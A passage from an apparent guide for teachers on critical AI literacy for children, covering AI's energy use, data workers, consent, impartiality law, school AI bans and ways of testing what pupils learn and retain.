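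EcoPrompt proposes that chatbots show an estimate of each answer's environmental impact, with pictures in place of numbers for young children. It also proposes that lessons cover companies' decisions and ask who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it. The proposal for lessons is more important. The IEA calculates that improving a data centre's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its electricity use by about a quarter. Pupils can't achieve anything comparable by asking for one-word answers, and a display beside every answer could make them think that the problem is theirs to solve.

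The researchers warn against constant reminders and "moralized feedback", which children may find nagging and which can put too much responsibility on individuals. They don't want children to conclude that everyday use of AI is inherently harmful. They hope children will learn to judge when AI is useful, much as they learn when a calculator helps in mathematics. Their own game doesn't quite follow this advice, since a warning about the lake appears each time a player sends a message to the AI helper.

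After playing the game, a seven-year-old may ask whether it was bad to ask a chatbot about volcanoes. The teacher can say no, because one short answer uses about as much electricity as a few seconds of television. If the child then wants the chatbot to make videos of volcanoes, the class can use the tape measure to show how much more electricity that would take.

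## Teaching disputed claims fairly

A teacher who tells a seven-year-old that it wasn't bad to ask a chatbot about volcanoes is making a value judgement and supporting it with an estimate. That is a sensible way to reassure a young child. With 13-year-olds, the teacher should separate the judgement from the estimate, because pupils can check the estimate and still disagree about what counts as bad.

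### Facts, estimates and value judgements

Suppose a classroom poster reads "AI steals from artists, wastes water and exploits workers." Companies did copy artists' pictures without asking. Whether they broke the law depends on the country and the case, and "steals" is also a moral judgement. "Wastes water" combines an estimate of how much water an answer uses with a judgement that the answer wasn't worth it. Surveys can show that some data workers earn less than they need to live on, but pupils have to decide when low pay counts as exploitation.

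Pupils aged about 11 and over can break the slogan into separate sentences and label each one as a fact, an estimate or a value judgement. The teacher then treats each kind differently.

| Kind of statement | Example | How to teach it | If a pupil disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | People are paid to rank chatbot answers | State it plainly and show the evidence | Look at the evidence together and correct the mistake |
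| Uncertain estimate | A short answer uses between a few drops and a teaspoon of water | Give the range, the date and what the figure counts | Find out whether the pupil's figure counts something else |
| Value judgement | Pupils should refuse to use AI | Ask for reasons, and add any strong one the class has missed | Test the reasons, but leave the conclusion to the pupil |

Older pupils can practise on a real speech. In NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, explains why the city is stopping younger pupils from using generative AI at school. He said he had yet to see a study showing that it benefits pupils of that age, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. Evidence from a good independent study could address that objection. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes mixed research,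 in which some studies find that AI tutors improve learning and others link AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. Mamdani also compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely. That comparison depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable for a child, which no study could settle alone.

### Whether critical lessons are advocacy

A lesson can push pupils towards a conclusion without containing a false statement. Lessons on consent, labour and energy all start from a harm, so a pupil who has had all three may know about lawsuits, traumatised moderators and evaporated water but nothing about who benefits. Some materials go further. Several of Furze's questions assume their answers, and in EcoPrompt's farm game AI always harms the lake. In the tradition behind critical literacy, pupils are also expected to act on what they learn, so teachers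 can be tempted to choose the action for them.

Generative AI has real benefits for some children. The Alan Turing Institute's *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025) reports a survey of 780 children aged 8 to 12 and their parents. Of the children with additional learning needs, 53 per cent said they "always" used generative AI to help express thoughts they couldn't easily communicate, compared with 20 per cent of other children. A lesson that leaves out this benefit misrepresents what refusing AI would mean for some pupils, possibly including some in the room.

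Supporters of critical lessons reply that lessons on use alone also take a side. A six-week course on writing better prompts treats the decision to use AI as already made, and pupils may conclude that nobody sensible objects. This is true, but it only shows that both kinds of lesson can be one-sided. Critical lessons need to include a real benefit of AI, and lessons on prompts a real objection to it. A teacher can check the balance by asking whether a pupil who argued well for the opposite conclusion would get the same mark.

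Both lessons should present refusing to use AI as an option. *Generative AI in Education*, a teacher's guide from Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public influence over AI, says that wanting more AI in schools and wholly rejecting it are both legitimate positions. Pupils can learn why some people refuse, what they give up and what they do instead. Pupils should also notice that different reasons for refusing depend on different evidence. Someone who refuses short text answers to save electricity has a weak case on current figures, but an objection to training on unlicensed books doesn't depend on figures.

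At a 2025 conference, Mhairi Aitken of the Turing Institute said that primary pupils in its workshops strongly preferred ordinary art materials, partly because they took little pride in AI-generated work (Tes, *Educators told to listen to primary pupils’ views on AI*, 2025). But a child quoted in Children's Parliament's *Generative A.I Use and Children’s Rights* (2025) thought that the idea still belonged to the person and that AI had only "put it onto paper".

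### What the law requires in England

Schools in England have a legal duty to handle political issues fairly. The Education Act 1996 forbids them to promote partisan political views, and section 407 requires maintained schools to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views". Similar rules cover academies and independent schools.

The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools*, last updated in March 2025, says that balance doesn't require equal time or an opposing view for every fact. A teacher can explain the science of climate change without presenting denial as an alternative, but should present different views on what to do about it. By the same reasoning, a teacher can state that data workers exist and that data centres use electricity. Whether Parliament should make AI companies pay for training data is a political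 issue, so pupils should hear both sides.

The Department also counts some campaigns to change a company's behaviour as political issues, which affects the suggestion that a class write to the supplier of its AI tools. Asking who labels the data is probably fine because it is a request for information, but demanding higher pay for the labellers looks more like a campaign. Maintained schools must not let pupils under 12 take part in partisan political activity. In one of the Department's examples, a women's group visiting a school has a petition on its website for gender quotas on company boards, and the school must not let the group have pupils sign it during the session. The same would apply to a visitor with a petition about AI and copyright.

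Teachers may share their own political opinions, but the Department advises against it unless they are confident they can do so without promoting those opinions. Schools are also responsible for the content of visitors' talks and outside materials. This applies equally to a technology company's presentation on the future of work and a documentary about a moderators' union.

Schools Week's *Political impartiality guidance* quotes a warning that the Department's guidance could create so much "uncertainty and caution" that schools engage less with political subjects. The education secretary at the time, Nadhim Zahawi, replied that nothing in it limited schools' freedom to teach them. He was right about the text, but a nervous teacher might still drop the lesson on data workers. It would be safer to keep the lesson and have pupils argue both sides of the disputed part, which the Department explicitly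 allows.

Germany has a comparable rule, though it is a professional principle and not a national law. Under the Beutelsbach Consensus, which came out of a 1976 conference of civic educators, teachers must not overwhelm pupils with a desired opinion and must present as controversial anything that is controversial in politics or scholarship. Pupils should also learn to analyse their own interests and look for ways to influence a political situation. This last principle leaves more room for the "taking action" part of critical literacy than the English rules do, provided that pupils choose the action.

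### Chatbot, demonstration or paper

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year ban on pupils' use of generative AI from its programme for two-year-olds up to 8th grade (about age 14), with exceptions for pupils with disabilities, those learning English and some career courses. The ban affects nearly 600,000 pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles restricted generative AI for pupils of all ages. Before that, pupils aged 13 or over could use approved tools after a lesson in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that about 378,000 pupils lost access on district laptops and tablets but can still use AI on their own devices unless they sign in with a school account.

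Neither ban stops schools from teaching about AI. A nine-year-old in New York can still label messages on paper or act out a web crawler. But the city's ban removes one reason for teachers to raise the subject, and the city requires AI lessons only in high school, as two 45-minute modules. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists the modules' subjects as how AI works, data privacy, bias and appropriate uses. The list omits data workers, copyright and energy.

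| Format | Best for | Main risk | New York, up to 8th grade | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils use a chatbot | Testing many prompts and looking for patterns | Hurtful or unsuitable output; age limits | Banned, with exceptions | Blocked on district devices |
| Teacher demonstrates one | Showing the whole class the same answer | The answer may not show what the teacher expected | Policy allows teacher-led screens but doesn't mention chatbots | Ban concerns pupils' access |
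| Cards, paper or saved answers | Consent, labour and energy | Examples go out of date | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The Turing Institute's workshops give teachers a good reason to check outputs before a lesson. Simple prompts occasionally produced inappropriate content, which the researchers kept from the children. According to Tes, a girl who repeatedly asked for a picture of a girl with brown skin kept getting one with white skin and found it distressing. Newer systems may be less likely to do this, as a conference delegate objected, but a teacher still can't know before the lesson what a system will produce. Using saved answers avoids this problem and also works where the software is blocked. Live use is justified when pupils need to test a system themselves, as in an audit.

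Pupils will also see generative AI when nobody planned it. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that Google now uses it to summarise search results by default, and that Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the summaries. That instruction is hard to follow once a pupil has read one. Victor Lee of Stanford University told Klein that switching off generative AI for a whole school is very difficult and may be impossible. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, called it "a lazy argument" to say that schools therefore shouldn't try. Pupils aged 12 to 15 can debate this well because Lee's claim is about what is technically possible and Clancy's is about what schools should do.

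### The Workshop in a Box

Connected by Data's guide comes from its "workshop in a box", a discussion lesson for ages 10 to 18 that England's Department for Education commissioned. Pupils don't need a chatbot. In the 50-minute version, small groups use printed cards to discuss the benefits and problems of different AI tools, read worksheets on issues such as environmental impact, and vote on statements about AI in education. Starting with benefits as well as problems is a simple way to avoid a one-sided lesson.

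The guide suggests holding votes by labelling one end of the room "agree" and the other "disagree". Pupils stand where their opinion lies, explain their position, and may move if somebody convinces them. Groups in the original project voted on ten statements developed with the Department and ten suggested by pupils, and their views went to an international summit in January 2026. These votes record what pupils think, which is useful to a school choosing its AI policy, but they don't show how well pupils understand the issues.

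The main weakness is lack of time. The short version allows 10 to 15 minutes for two or three worksheets, or roughly five minutes for each issue. That is enough to find out that people disagree about AI's water use, but not to work out why the figures differ. The lead author, Davies (2025), acknowledges in *Bit and pieces* that even a two-hour session greatly limits the depth of discussion. A teacher with one lesson would do better to choose a single issue.

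The guide lists eight concerns that pupils may raise, including copyright and job losses, but not the treatment of data workers. Its example answers include some disputed claims about AI's limits, such as the claim that AI can't create new ideas beyond patterns in its training data. The guide was last updated in January 2026, and models have improved a great deal since, so teachers should treat statements about what AI can't do as estimates that may be out of date.

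### When a school criticises AI and uses it

Pupils will notice if their geography teacher criticises AI's energy use and their English teacher sets homework that requires a chatbot. They will also notice if the school bans AI for pupils while teachers plan lessons with it. New York's policy permits this, although it bars teachers from using AI for grading. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* states the contrast in its title.

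In the Turing Institute's survey of 1,001 British teachers, three in five used generative AI at work, and 85 per cent of those said it made them more productive. Of the teachers who knew that their pupils used it for schoolwork, 49 per cent thought it had harmed pupils' engagement in class. Aitken called this an "inconsistency" that needs more research. Teachers could defend it on the grounds that a teacher who generates a worksheet already knows how to write one, while a pupil who generates an essay may never learn to. But that defence only concerns learning, so a teacher who objects to pupils using AI because AI companies mistreat data workers has the same reason to object to generating worksheets.

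Teachers should be honest with pupils about when AI helped to prepare a lesson and explain why the school allows it. If homework requires AI, pupils who object should have another way to do it that earns the same marks.

### Worry and responsibility

The best British evidence on how children react to AI's environmental impact comes from the Turing Institute's workshops with Children's Parliament, a Scottish children's rights charity. Forty children aged 9 to 11 from two state schools spent three days exploring generative AI and discussing its future. Environmental impact was a significant concern and strongly influenced how they felt about the technology. Some chose not to use generative AI after learning how much energy and water it uses. Many proposed action on its environmental impact when asked how they would like people to develop and use AI in future.

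The Institute presents such decisions as informed choices, and the children's proposals suggest that they didn't simply feel helpless. But its summary doesn't say how many children refused or what figures they had heard. A child may reasonably stop using AI after hearing that a prompt uses a bottle of water, but might carry on if told that it uses five drops. The workshops also didn't measure anxiety, so they can't show whether learning about AI's environmental impact makes children more worried or how long any worry lasts.

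In 2012 the Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala published a survey of how 12-year-olds cope with worry about climate change. Children who focused on what they could do themselves were more engaged with the environment but also tended to feel worse. Those who found reasons for hope, such as trust in other people's efforts, were engaged and tended to feel better. These findings are correlations and don't concern AI, but they are a reason not to end a lesson by asking each child to promise to use AI less.

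Such a promise would also be aimed at the wrong people. In the Turing Institute's survey, 22 per cent of children had used generative AI, which is about six in a class of 28. The figure is probably higher now, but even a class of heavy users doesn't decide where a company builds a data centre or what it pays a contractor. A better ending is a table headed "Who could change this?", with columns for pupils, the school, companies and governments. Pupils can decide whether to make a video for fun, and the school can choose its software. Companies can change pay and cooling systems, and governments can require companies to publish figures. The class should then look for something someone in each column has already done, such as Kenya's moderators forming a union.

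If a child is still upset, the teacher should deal with that before discussing the argument. Connected by Data recommends ground rules that include a right to pass. It also recommends a "parking lot", a list on the wall of questions the class can't settle that day.

### What teachers need to know

Teachers' confidence with AI tools is a poor guide to whether they can explain how companies build them. In the Turing Institute's survey, 88 per cent of teachers who used generative AI felt confident using their tools, and 61 per cent trusted them. These figures measure functional literacy at best. The Finnish pupils rated their understanding of social media far above what they could explain, and adults may well overrate their own understanding too.

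*Generative AI in secondary schools*, from the University of Edinburgh's Generative AI Laboratory, describes a project to provide workshops for teachers, particularly in poorer areas, because they often lack opportunities to learn about AI. Most schools can't wait for such projects. A teacher can prepare by writing short answers, without notes, to three questions: how a drawing on a school website could become training data, what happens after a data worker chooses between two answers, and what a published figure for water use per prompt includes. Anyone who gets stuck on one should look it up before the lesson or start with a different topic.

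## Testing what pupils learn and whether it lasts

Asking pupils to write short answers without notes is also a good test, because it shows whether they can explain something or only recognise the right words. A lesson might also change what pupils remember and how they behave. A pupil may remember that data workers exist without knowing what those workers do, or understand scraping and still upload a friend's photo to a picture generator without asking.

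### Recall, explanation, attitude and behaviour

A teacher can test recall by asking "What is a data worker?" To test explanation, the teacher can ask "Why might a chatbot become long-winded if the people ranking its answers are in a hurry?", provided they haven't already given the class the answer. "Should companies ask before they train on someone's drawing?" is a question about attitude. To observe behaviour, the teacher has to watch what pupils do during a task about something else, such as whether a group making a poster asks who took the photos it wants.

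Progress on one measure of AI literacy doesn't guarantee progress on another. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed two cohorts of adults through a course on using AI. The trainees improved on the quizzes at the end of each unit, but their scores on two general tests of AI literacy did not rise significantly. The first cohort had only 13 trainees, so the general tests could have missed a modest gain. Even so, a quiz at the end of a lesson may show only that pupils remember what they have just been taught.

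Attitude scales can also fail to show progress when pupils score high from the start. In *Fostering Elementary Students' AI Literacy in a Learning Environment*, researchers randomly assigned 145 fifth-graders to work for three weeks either with generative AI or without technology. The AI group improved more at using AI, but both groups' ethics scores started high and stayed high. Pupils who already agree strongly that AI should be fair have little room to score higher after a lesson.

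Changing pupils' attitudes is also a poor goal for lessons on disputed subjects. A lesson on AI's energy use hasn't failed if pupils like AI as much as they did before. A teacher can still ask about attitudes anonymously, without marking the answers, to check that the lesson isn't pushing the whole class in one direction.

Much of the research on younger children doesn't test understanding closely. *Artificial intelligence literacy education in primary schools* (Yim and Su, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and found that researchers mostly judged learning from surveys, interviews and the things pupils made. *Learning AI Early* (DeHoog and Zhu, 2026), which covers 24 reviews of AI education, repeats one review's conclusion that few studies systematically check whether young learners understand the concepts. The Finnish pupils' overconfidence about social media shows why a survey alone could make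 a weak lesson look successful.

### A short scoring guide

The same Finnish study offers a good model for marking explanations. Pupils explained how Instagram could work out what an imaginary user called Jarmo is like. Vartiainen and colleagues gave no credit to answers that named no data and put general answers, such as "it collects pretty much everything of him", in a middle category. The top category was for answers that named several kinds of data and described how the company collects them.

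The guide below applies this idea to consent, labour and energy, for pupils aged about 11 and over. The sample answers are invented. Each question describes a situation the class hasn't discussed, so pupils can't simply repeat an example from the lesson.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swimming club puts a photo of its team on its website. How could the photo become training data, and did the swimmers agree to that? | "AI steals everything on the internet." | "A company could copy it, because anyone can see the website." | "A program follows a link to the page and copies the photo and the caption. The swimmers may have agreed to the website but not to training AI. I'd have to ask the club what they signed." |
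| Someone is paid to compare two chatbot answers. What does that change, and is it a fair job? | "It's slavery." | "They pick the better answer so the chatbot improves. They don't get paid much." | "Their choices train a model that scores answers, so the chatbot gives more answers like the ones they picked. I can't say if it's fair until I know the pay and whether they get paid for waiting." |
| A poster says, "Every AI question wastes a bottle of water." Is it right? | "Yes, AI is killing the planet." | "No, it's less than that." | "Not for a short answer, which takes between a few drops and a teaspoon. A video takes a lot more, so the poster should say what it counted. 'Wastes' is an opinion." |

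To earn two points, an answer needs a correct step-by-step account and should say what the pupil would still have to find out. The zero-point answers all give a verdict without explaining anything. A favourable verdict such as "It's fine, because they put it online" also scores zero. A two-point answer keeps its score if the pupil adds "so I won't use it" or "and I don't mind".

Teachers should decide before marking which other explanations they will accept, so that they don't mark down a partly correct one, as the Finnish scheme for biased pictures did. On the labour question, an answer about filters is as correct as one about ranking if the explanation is sound.

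Teachers who hope their lesson worked can easily mark too generously. A teacher can reduce this risk by covering the names and dates and shuffling the answers from before and after the lesson. A colleague can also mark 20 of the answers separately so that the two can compare marks. In the Finnish study, a third researcher independently marked about a fifth of the answers and agreed with the first marker on 83 per cent of those. Pupils aged 6 to 8 can answer aloud, or draw where a question to a chatbot goes and explain the drawing while an adult writes down what they say.

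### Telling criticism from blanket distrust

A pupil who says that everything about AI is bad will agree with every accurate criticism in a test, so the test should also include false criticisms and true statements in AI's favour. The table gives one example of each kind.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Critical of AI | Some data workers earn less than they need to live on. | A picture generator keeps a copy of every picture it learned from. |
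| Favourable to AI | A short chatbot answer uses much less electricity than boiling a litre of water. | If you delete your photo from a website, a model that has trained on it forgets it. |

Suppose a class judges eight statements, two of each kind. A pupil who accepts every criticism and rejects everything favourable gets four right, as does a pupil who does the opposite. That is the average score from tossing a coin. A pupil who has learned to judge claims should get six or more, with the mistakes spread across both rows. Eight statements are too few to grade one child reliably, but a teacher can see from the totals whether a class leans one way.

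Telling adults to be suspicious of AI isn't enough to make them better judges of it. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people advice from an AI system on classifying images of geometric shapes, and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Calling for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to lower it, according to TRR 318, the German research centre where Peters and Scharlau work. Participants needed to know which advice to reject, and they couldn't learn that from a general warning.

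### Two hours of practice

The best evidence that a short lesson can change what pupils do comes from a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't, all aged about 13 to 15. The workshop briefly explained how chatbots generate text and why they make mistakes. Pupils then discussed faulty answers. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good reply, tried it and improved it.

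Two days later, each pupil had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this. The problems were on paper, so pupils couldn't paste them into the chatbot.

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3, so the groups differed more in how they worked than in what they produced.

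Questionnaires would have missed nearly all of this, so they are no substitute for watching pupils work. Before the science problems, pupils had rated their trust in AI, their grasp of its limits and how well they monitored their own thinking. Their final scores had a correlation of 0.01 with their ratings on AI and 0.04 with their ratings on monitoring their thinking, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The workshop also didn't reliably change pupils' answers in any of the six areas the AI questionnaire covered. Self-ratings may sometimes be useful, though, because an earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that pupils who said they monitored their thinking also used the chatbot better.

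The comparison between the groups has weaknesses. Which classes attended the workshop depended on the timetable, and the researchers had no earlier science scores to show that the groups were equally able. The main results also leave out 46 of the 162 pupils who began, because 27 attended the workshop but were absent for the test and 19 didn't finish all six problems. If the absent pupils were mostly the less keen ones, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

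Clerc and colleagues say that the study should not be read as evidence of lasting learning. It also provides little evidence about critical AI literacy, because the workshop taught pupils to use a chatbot and check its answers, and the tests had no questions about where training data comes from, who labels it or how much energy AI uses.

### Four minutes of reading

A much shorter lesson was less successful and did not reduce students' over-reliance on wrong answers from ChatGPT. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19 to read one of two texts. One gave general information about ChatGPT. The other, which took students a little over four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely.

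The students then tried eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9 per cent in the other group, but the difference was not significant. The students who had read the longer text also rejected 36.8 per cent of the correct answers, significantly more than the 19.1 per cent rejected by the other group.

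The study had 19 students in one group and 17 in the other, which gave it a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, so it can't rule out that short lessons sometimes reduce reliance on wrong answers. Its students were also volunteers from ten schools and older than the pupils in most AI literacy lessons. But it shows how a lesson can seem to work when it hasn't. Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, yet they made slightly worse decisions overall.

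Both experiments recorded how often people accepted something good and how often they accepted something bad. The gap between the two rates roughly measures how well they could tell good from bad.

| | Accepted the good | Accepted the bad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, workshop | 74.4% of complete prompts | 51.5% of incomplete prompts | 22.9 points |
| France, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |
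| Estonia, longer text | 63.2% of correct answers | 48.7% of wrong answers | 14.5 points |
| Estonia, shorter text | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |

In both countries, those who had more teaching accepted fewer of the prompts or answers they judged. The French pupils mainly became choosier about bad prompts, while the Estonian students mainly rejected good answers, which looks more like blanket distrust. This pattern is only suggestive, because the French workshop's effect on the gap was not statistically significant, the Estonian groups were very small, and judging prompts is a different task from judging answers.

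Practice may explain the contrast. The French pupils had tried out prompts and seen which worked, while the Estonians had only read that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Similarly, if pupils in a lesson on water use hear only about exaggerated figures, they may decide that all figures are lies, so they should practise on a mixture of sound and unsound claims.

### What PISA 2029 will assess

PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, and usually adds an "innovative domain", a subject outside those three. In 2029 the innovative domain will be media and AI literacy, according to the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The OECD's *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy* says the assessment will provide evidence on whether young people have had opportunities to learn to engage critically with digital and AI tools.

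The first draft of the assessment framework came out in February 2026. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject into five competences, each with low, intermediate and high levels. The OECD will revise these levels after a pilot study and a field trial.

| Competence | Share of test time | Example task in the draft | Where consent, labour or energy could come in |
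|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse and evaluate | 25% | Decide whether a picture is an advertisement or made by AI, and say why | Asking who benefits from a message |
| Create | 25% | Make a meme with an editing tool | Copyright and the reuse of other people's work |
| Reflect and act ethically and responsibly | Part of the other 50% | Decide in which situations to use a chatbot | Sustainability, at all three levels |
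| Access and use | Part of the other 50% | Choose privacy settings for an account | Keeping personal data out of AI training |
| Participate and collaborate | Part of the other 50% | Advise a friend or relative on which uses of AI are risky | Respect for other people's rights |

The test will combine short questions with longer tasks in a simulated computer environment. In the draft's example, a student receives instructions in a chat window, looks at a news website, types search terms into a browser and compares pages in several tabs before sending an answer. This lets the OECD record what students do when they check a claim, as well as what they say they would do, which is all a questionnaire could record.

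The draft does tell students to consider who benefits from a message, including AI companies, and says that economic and political interests shape how the technology industry develops AI. But the draft competences, levels and example tasks never mention data workers, and none of the 15 example tasks is about copyright or energy. Sustainability appears in the levels for only one competence, which would get about a sixth of the test time if the OECD divided the second half equally. A country could probably do well on the test without teaching its pupils how companies build AI.

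The example tasks are only illustrations, and the final test may include one on data centres. Schools should still be careful about using the draft as a teaching plan. It describes what the OECD can measure across many countries in a limited time, and a discussion of whether a data worker's pay is fair would be hard to mark consistently across countries.

PISA also can't show whether pupils retain what they learn, because it tests different 15-year-olds in each round and each of them only once. Researchers could compare pupils who have had more and less teaching about AI if the student questionnaire covers this, but schools that teach AI may differ in many other ways. The innovative domain, which was learning in the digital world in 2025, usually changes between rounds, so there may not be a second round to compare.

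### Looking for a delayed test

None of the main classroom studies tested pupils weeks or months later to see whether they remembered the lessons, and *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?* had no test at all. DeHoog and Zhu conclude from their 24 reviews that we still know little about how young children's understanding of AI develops over time.

| Study | Participants | Last test | Losses | What the last test measured |
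|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Aged 18–19 | Same session | 6 of 42 excluded | Decisions about ChatGPT's answers |
| Clerc and colleagues | Aged 13–15 | Two days later | 46 of 162 excluded | Use of a chatbot in science |
| Vartiainen and colleagues, picture generators | Grades 4 and 7 | About a week later | 4 of 213 handed in no work | Explanations of bias |
| Vartiainen and colleagues, social media | Grades 5 and 8 | About a week later | 183 answered before, 191 after | Explanations of social media; self-ratings |
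| *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches* | Apparently adults | Five weeks later | 107 analysed, compared with 126 at the immediate test | Self-rated awareness |

None of these tests measured views on consent to AI training, the treatment of data workers or AI's environmental impact. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) has the longest interval in the table. It compared two ways of making people more aware of their own thinking when they use AI, and repeated its questionnaire at each stage. The timetable would work well in schools, but the questionnaire would not be enough, because the French pupils' ratings of their own thinking were unrelated to how well they did.

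The two Finnish studies probably involved mostly the same children, so they look at first like a year-long follow-up. Each had 209 pupils, with 129 in seven younger classes and 80 in five older ones, and the person who led the second set of lessons had worked with the same students in 2023.

The matching totals are a little odd, because some children usually move school in a year. The second paper's table of participants also lists the older group as 7th grade, while the text says 8th. The researchers may have carried the table over from the year before. Either way, the second study's questions were all about social media, so it didn't test what pupils remembered about biased pictures. Repeating the football-poster question in spring 2024, before any teaching, would have taken five minutes and given the researchers a one-year test of around 200 children.

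Vartiainen and colleagues give a good reason for such a test, citing Stella Vosniadou's research on science learning. She found that children's first ideas are hard to change and can survive years of teaching. Children may also keep an old idea alongside the correct one, as some of the teenagers who built language models did. A pupil could therefore give the scientific explanation right after a lesson and go back to the old one by half-term.

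Research on misinformation gives some idea of how fast learning might fade. In 2021, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published three experiments with *Bad News*, an online game that teaches people to recognise manipulative headlines. The benefit lasted at least three months when the researchers tested players regularly, but was no longer significant after two months without testing. The players were adults learning a different skill, so what pupils learn about AI may fade faster or slower. Still, the contrast suggests that answering questions again helps people keep what they learned. Teachers could use follow-up questions for this purpose, but researchers who keep testing pupils may produce some of the retention they measure.

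Attitudes can fade too. In 2013 Anne Liefländer and colleagues reported that a four-day environmental programme made German pupils feel more connected to nature. Four weeks later, the gain had lasted among the 9- and 10-year-olds but not among those aged 11 to 13. This is a reason to test age groups separately, though it is not direct evidence of whether children keep their views on AI's water use.

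### How many classes a good study needs

Researchers who want to compare pupils who had critical AI lessons with pupils who didn't, several months later, must first decide how small a difference they want to be able to detect. In the French study, the two groups' final scores differed by 1.09 points out of 20. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically spread around the average, was about 3.6, so the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, a realistic target for a short course.

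For a test that compares two equal groups of unrelated pupils, the number needed in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from the usual standard for statistical significance, which allows a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

Schools teach whole classes, however, and pupils in the same class resemble one another because they share a teacher and a neighbourhood. Each extra pupil from the same class therefore adds less information. Researchers measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.1 and each class has 25 pupils, they have to multiply the sample by:

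1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

Each group now needs 175 × 3.4 = 595 pupils, or 24 classes. The whole study needs 48 classes, or 1,200 pupils, more than ten times as many as Clerc and colleagues analysed.

Some pupils will be away on the day of the delayed test. If a fifth of every class is missing, each class has 20 pupils left and the multiplier falls to 2.9. Each group then needs about 508 pupils at the delayed test, or 26 classes. Losing whole classes is worse, and might happen if a teacher leaves or the school needs the time for exams. If a fifth of the classes drop out, each group has to start with 30 classes.

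Recruiting larger classes helps only a little. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, each group needs at least 18 classes, however large the classes are. Testing pupils before the lessons helps much more. If those scores predict half of the variation in later scores, both between pupils and between classes, the study needs about half as many classes. But if learning fades and the difference between groups halves to 0.15 standard deviations, the study needs four times as many classes.

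The same calculation gives reason for caution about small classroom experiments. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop but analysed the results as though the pupils were independent. If about 20 pupils from each class reached the final analysis and the intraclass correlation was 0.1, their 116 pupils provided about as much information as 40 independent ones. In an analysis that accounted for the grouping into classes, the large difference in follow-up questions might well remain significant, but the small difference in final scores, which only just reached significance, probably wouldn't.

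Researchers would also need to randomly choose which classes get the lessons first. The other classes could have them after the delayed test, so no child would miss out. The test should include pupils' own explanations, true and false claims about AI, and a task in which the critical question comes up without a prompt from the teacher.

### A delayed test in one classroom

A teacher can find out what their own class remembers without running a study of 60 classes. The teacher writes two versions of each question, such as one about a swimming club's photo and another about a poem in a school magazine. Half the class answers version A before the lesson and version B six weeks later, and the other half does the reverse. This way, if one version is easier, it won't look as though the whole class has improved or forgotten.

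The teacher shouldn't announce the later test or revise for it with the class. Pupils who were absent should take it when they return, because leaving them out can make the results look better than they are. Ten minutes is enough for one question on each subject the class has covered.

With a single class, a change in the average may be due to chance or something pupils saw on television, so the individual answers are more useful. If half the class has gone back to saying that a chatbot looks up its answers, the next lesson can begin with the paper model and the bag of word cards. If pupils remember that data workers exist but can't say what the workers' choices change, the teacher can repeat the vote on two chatbot answers.
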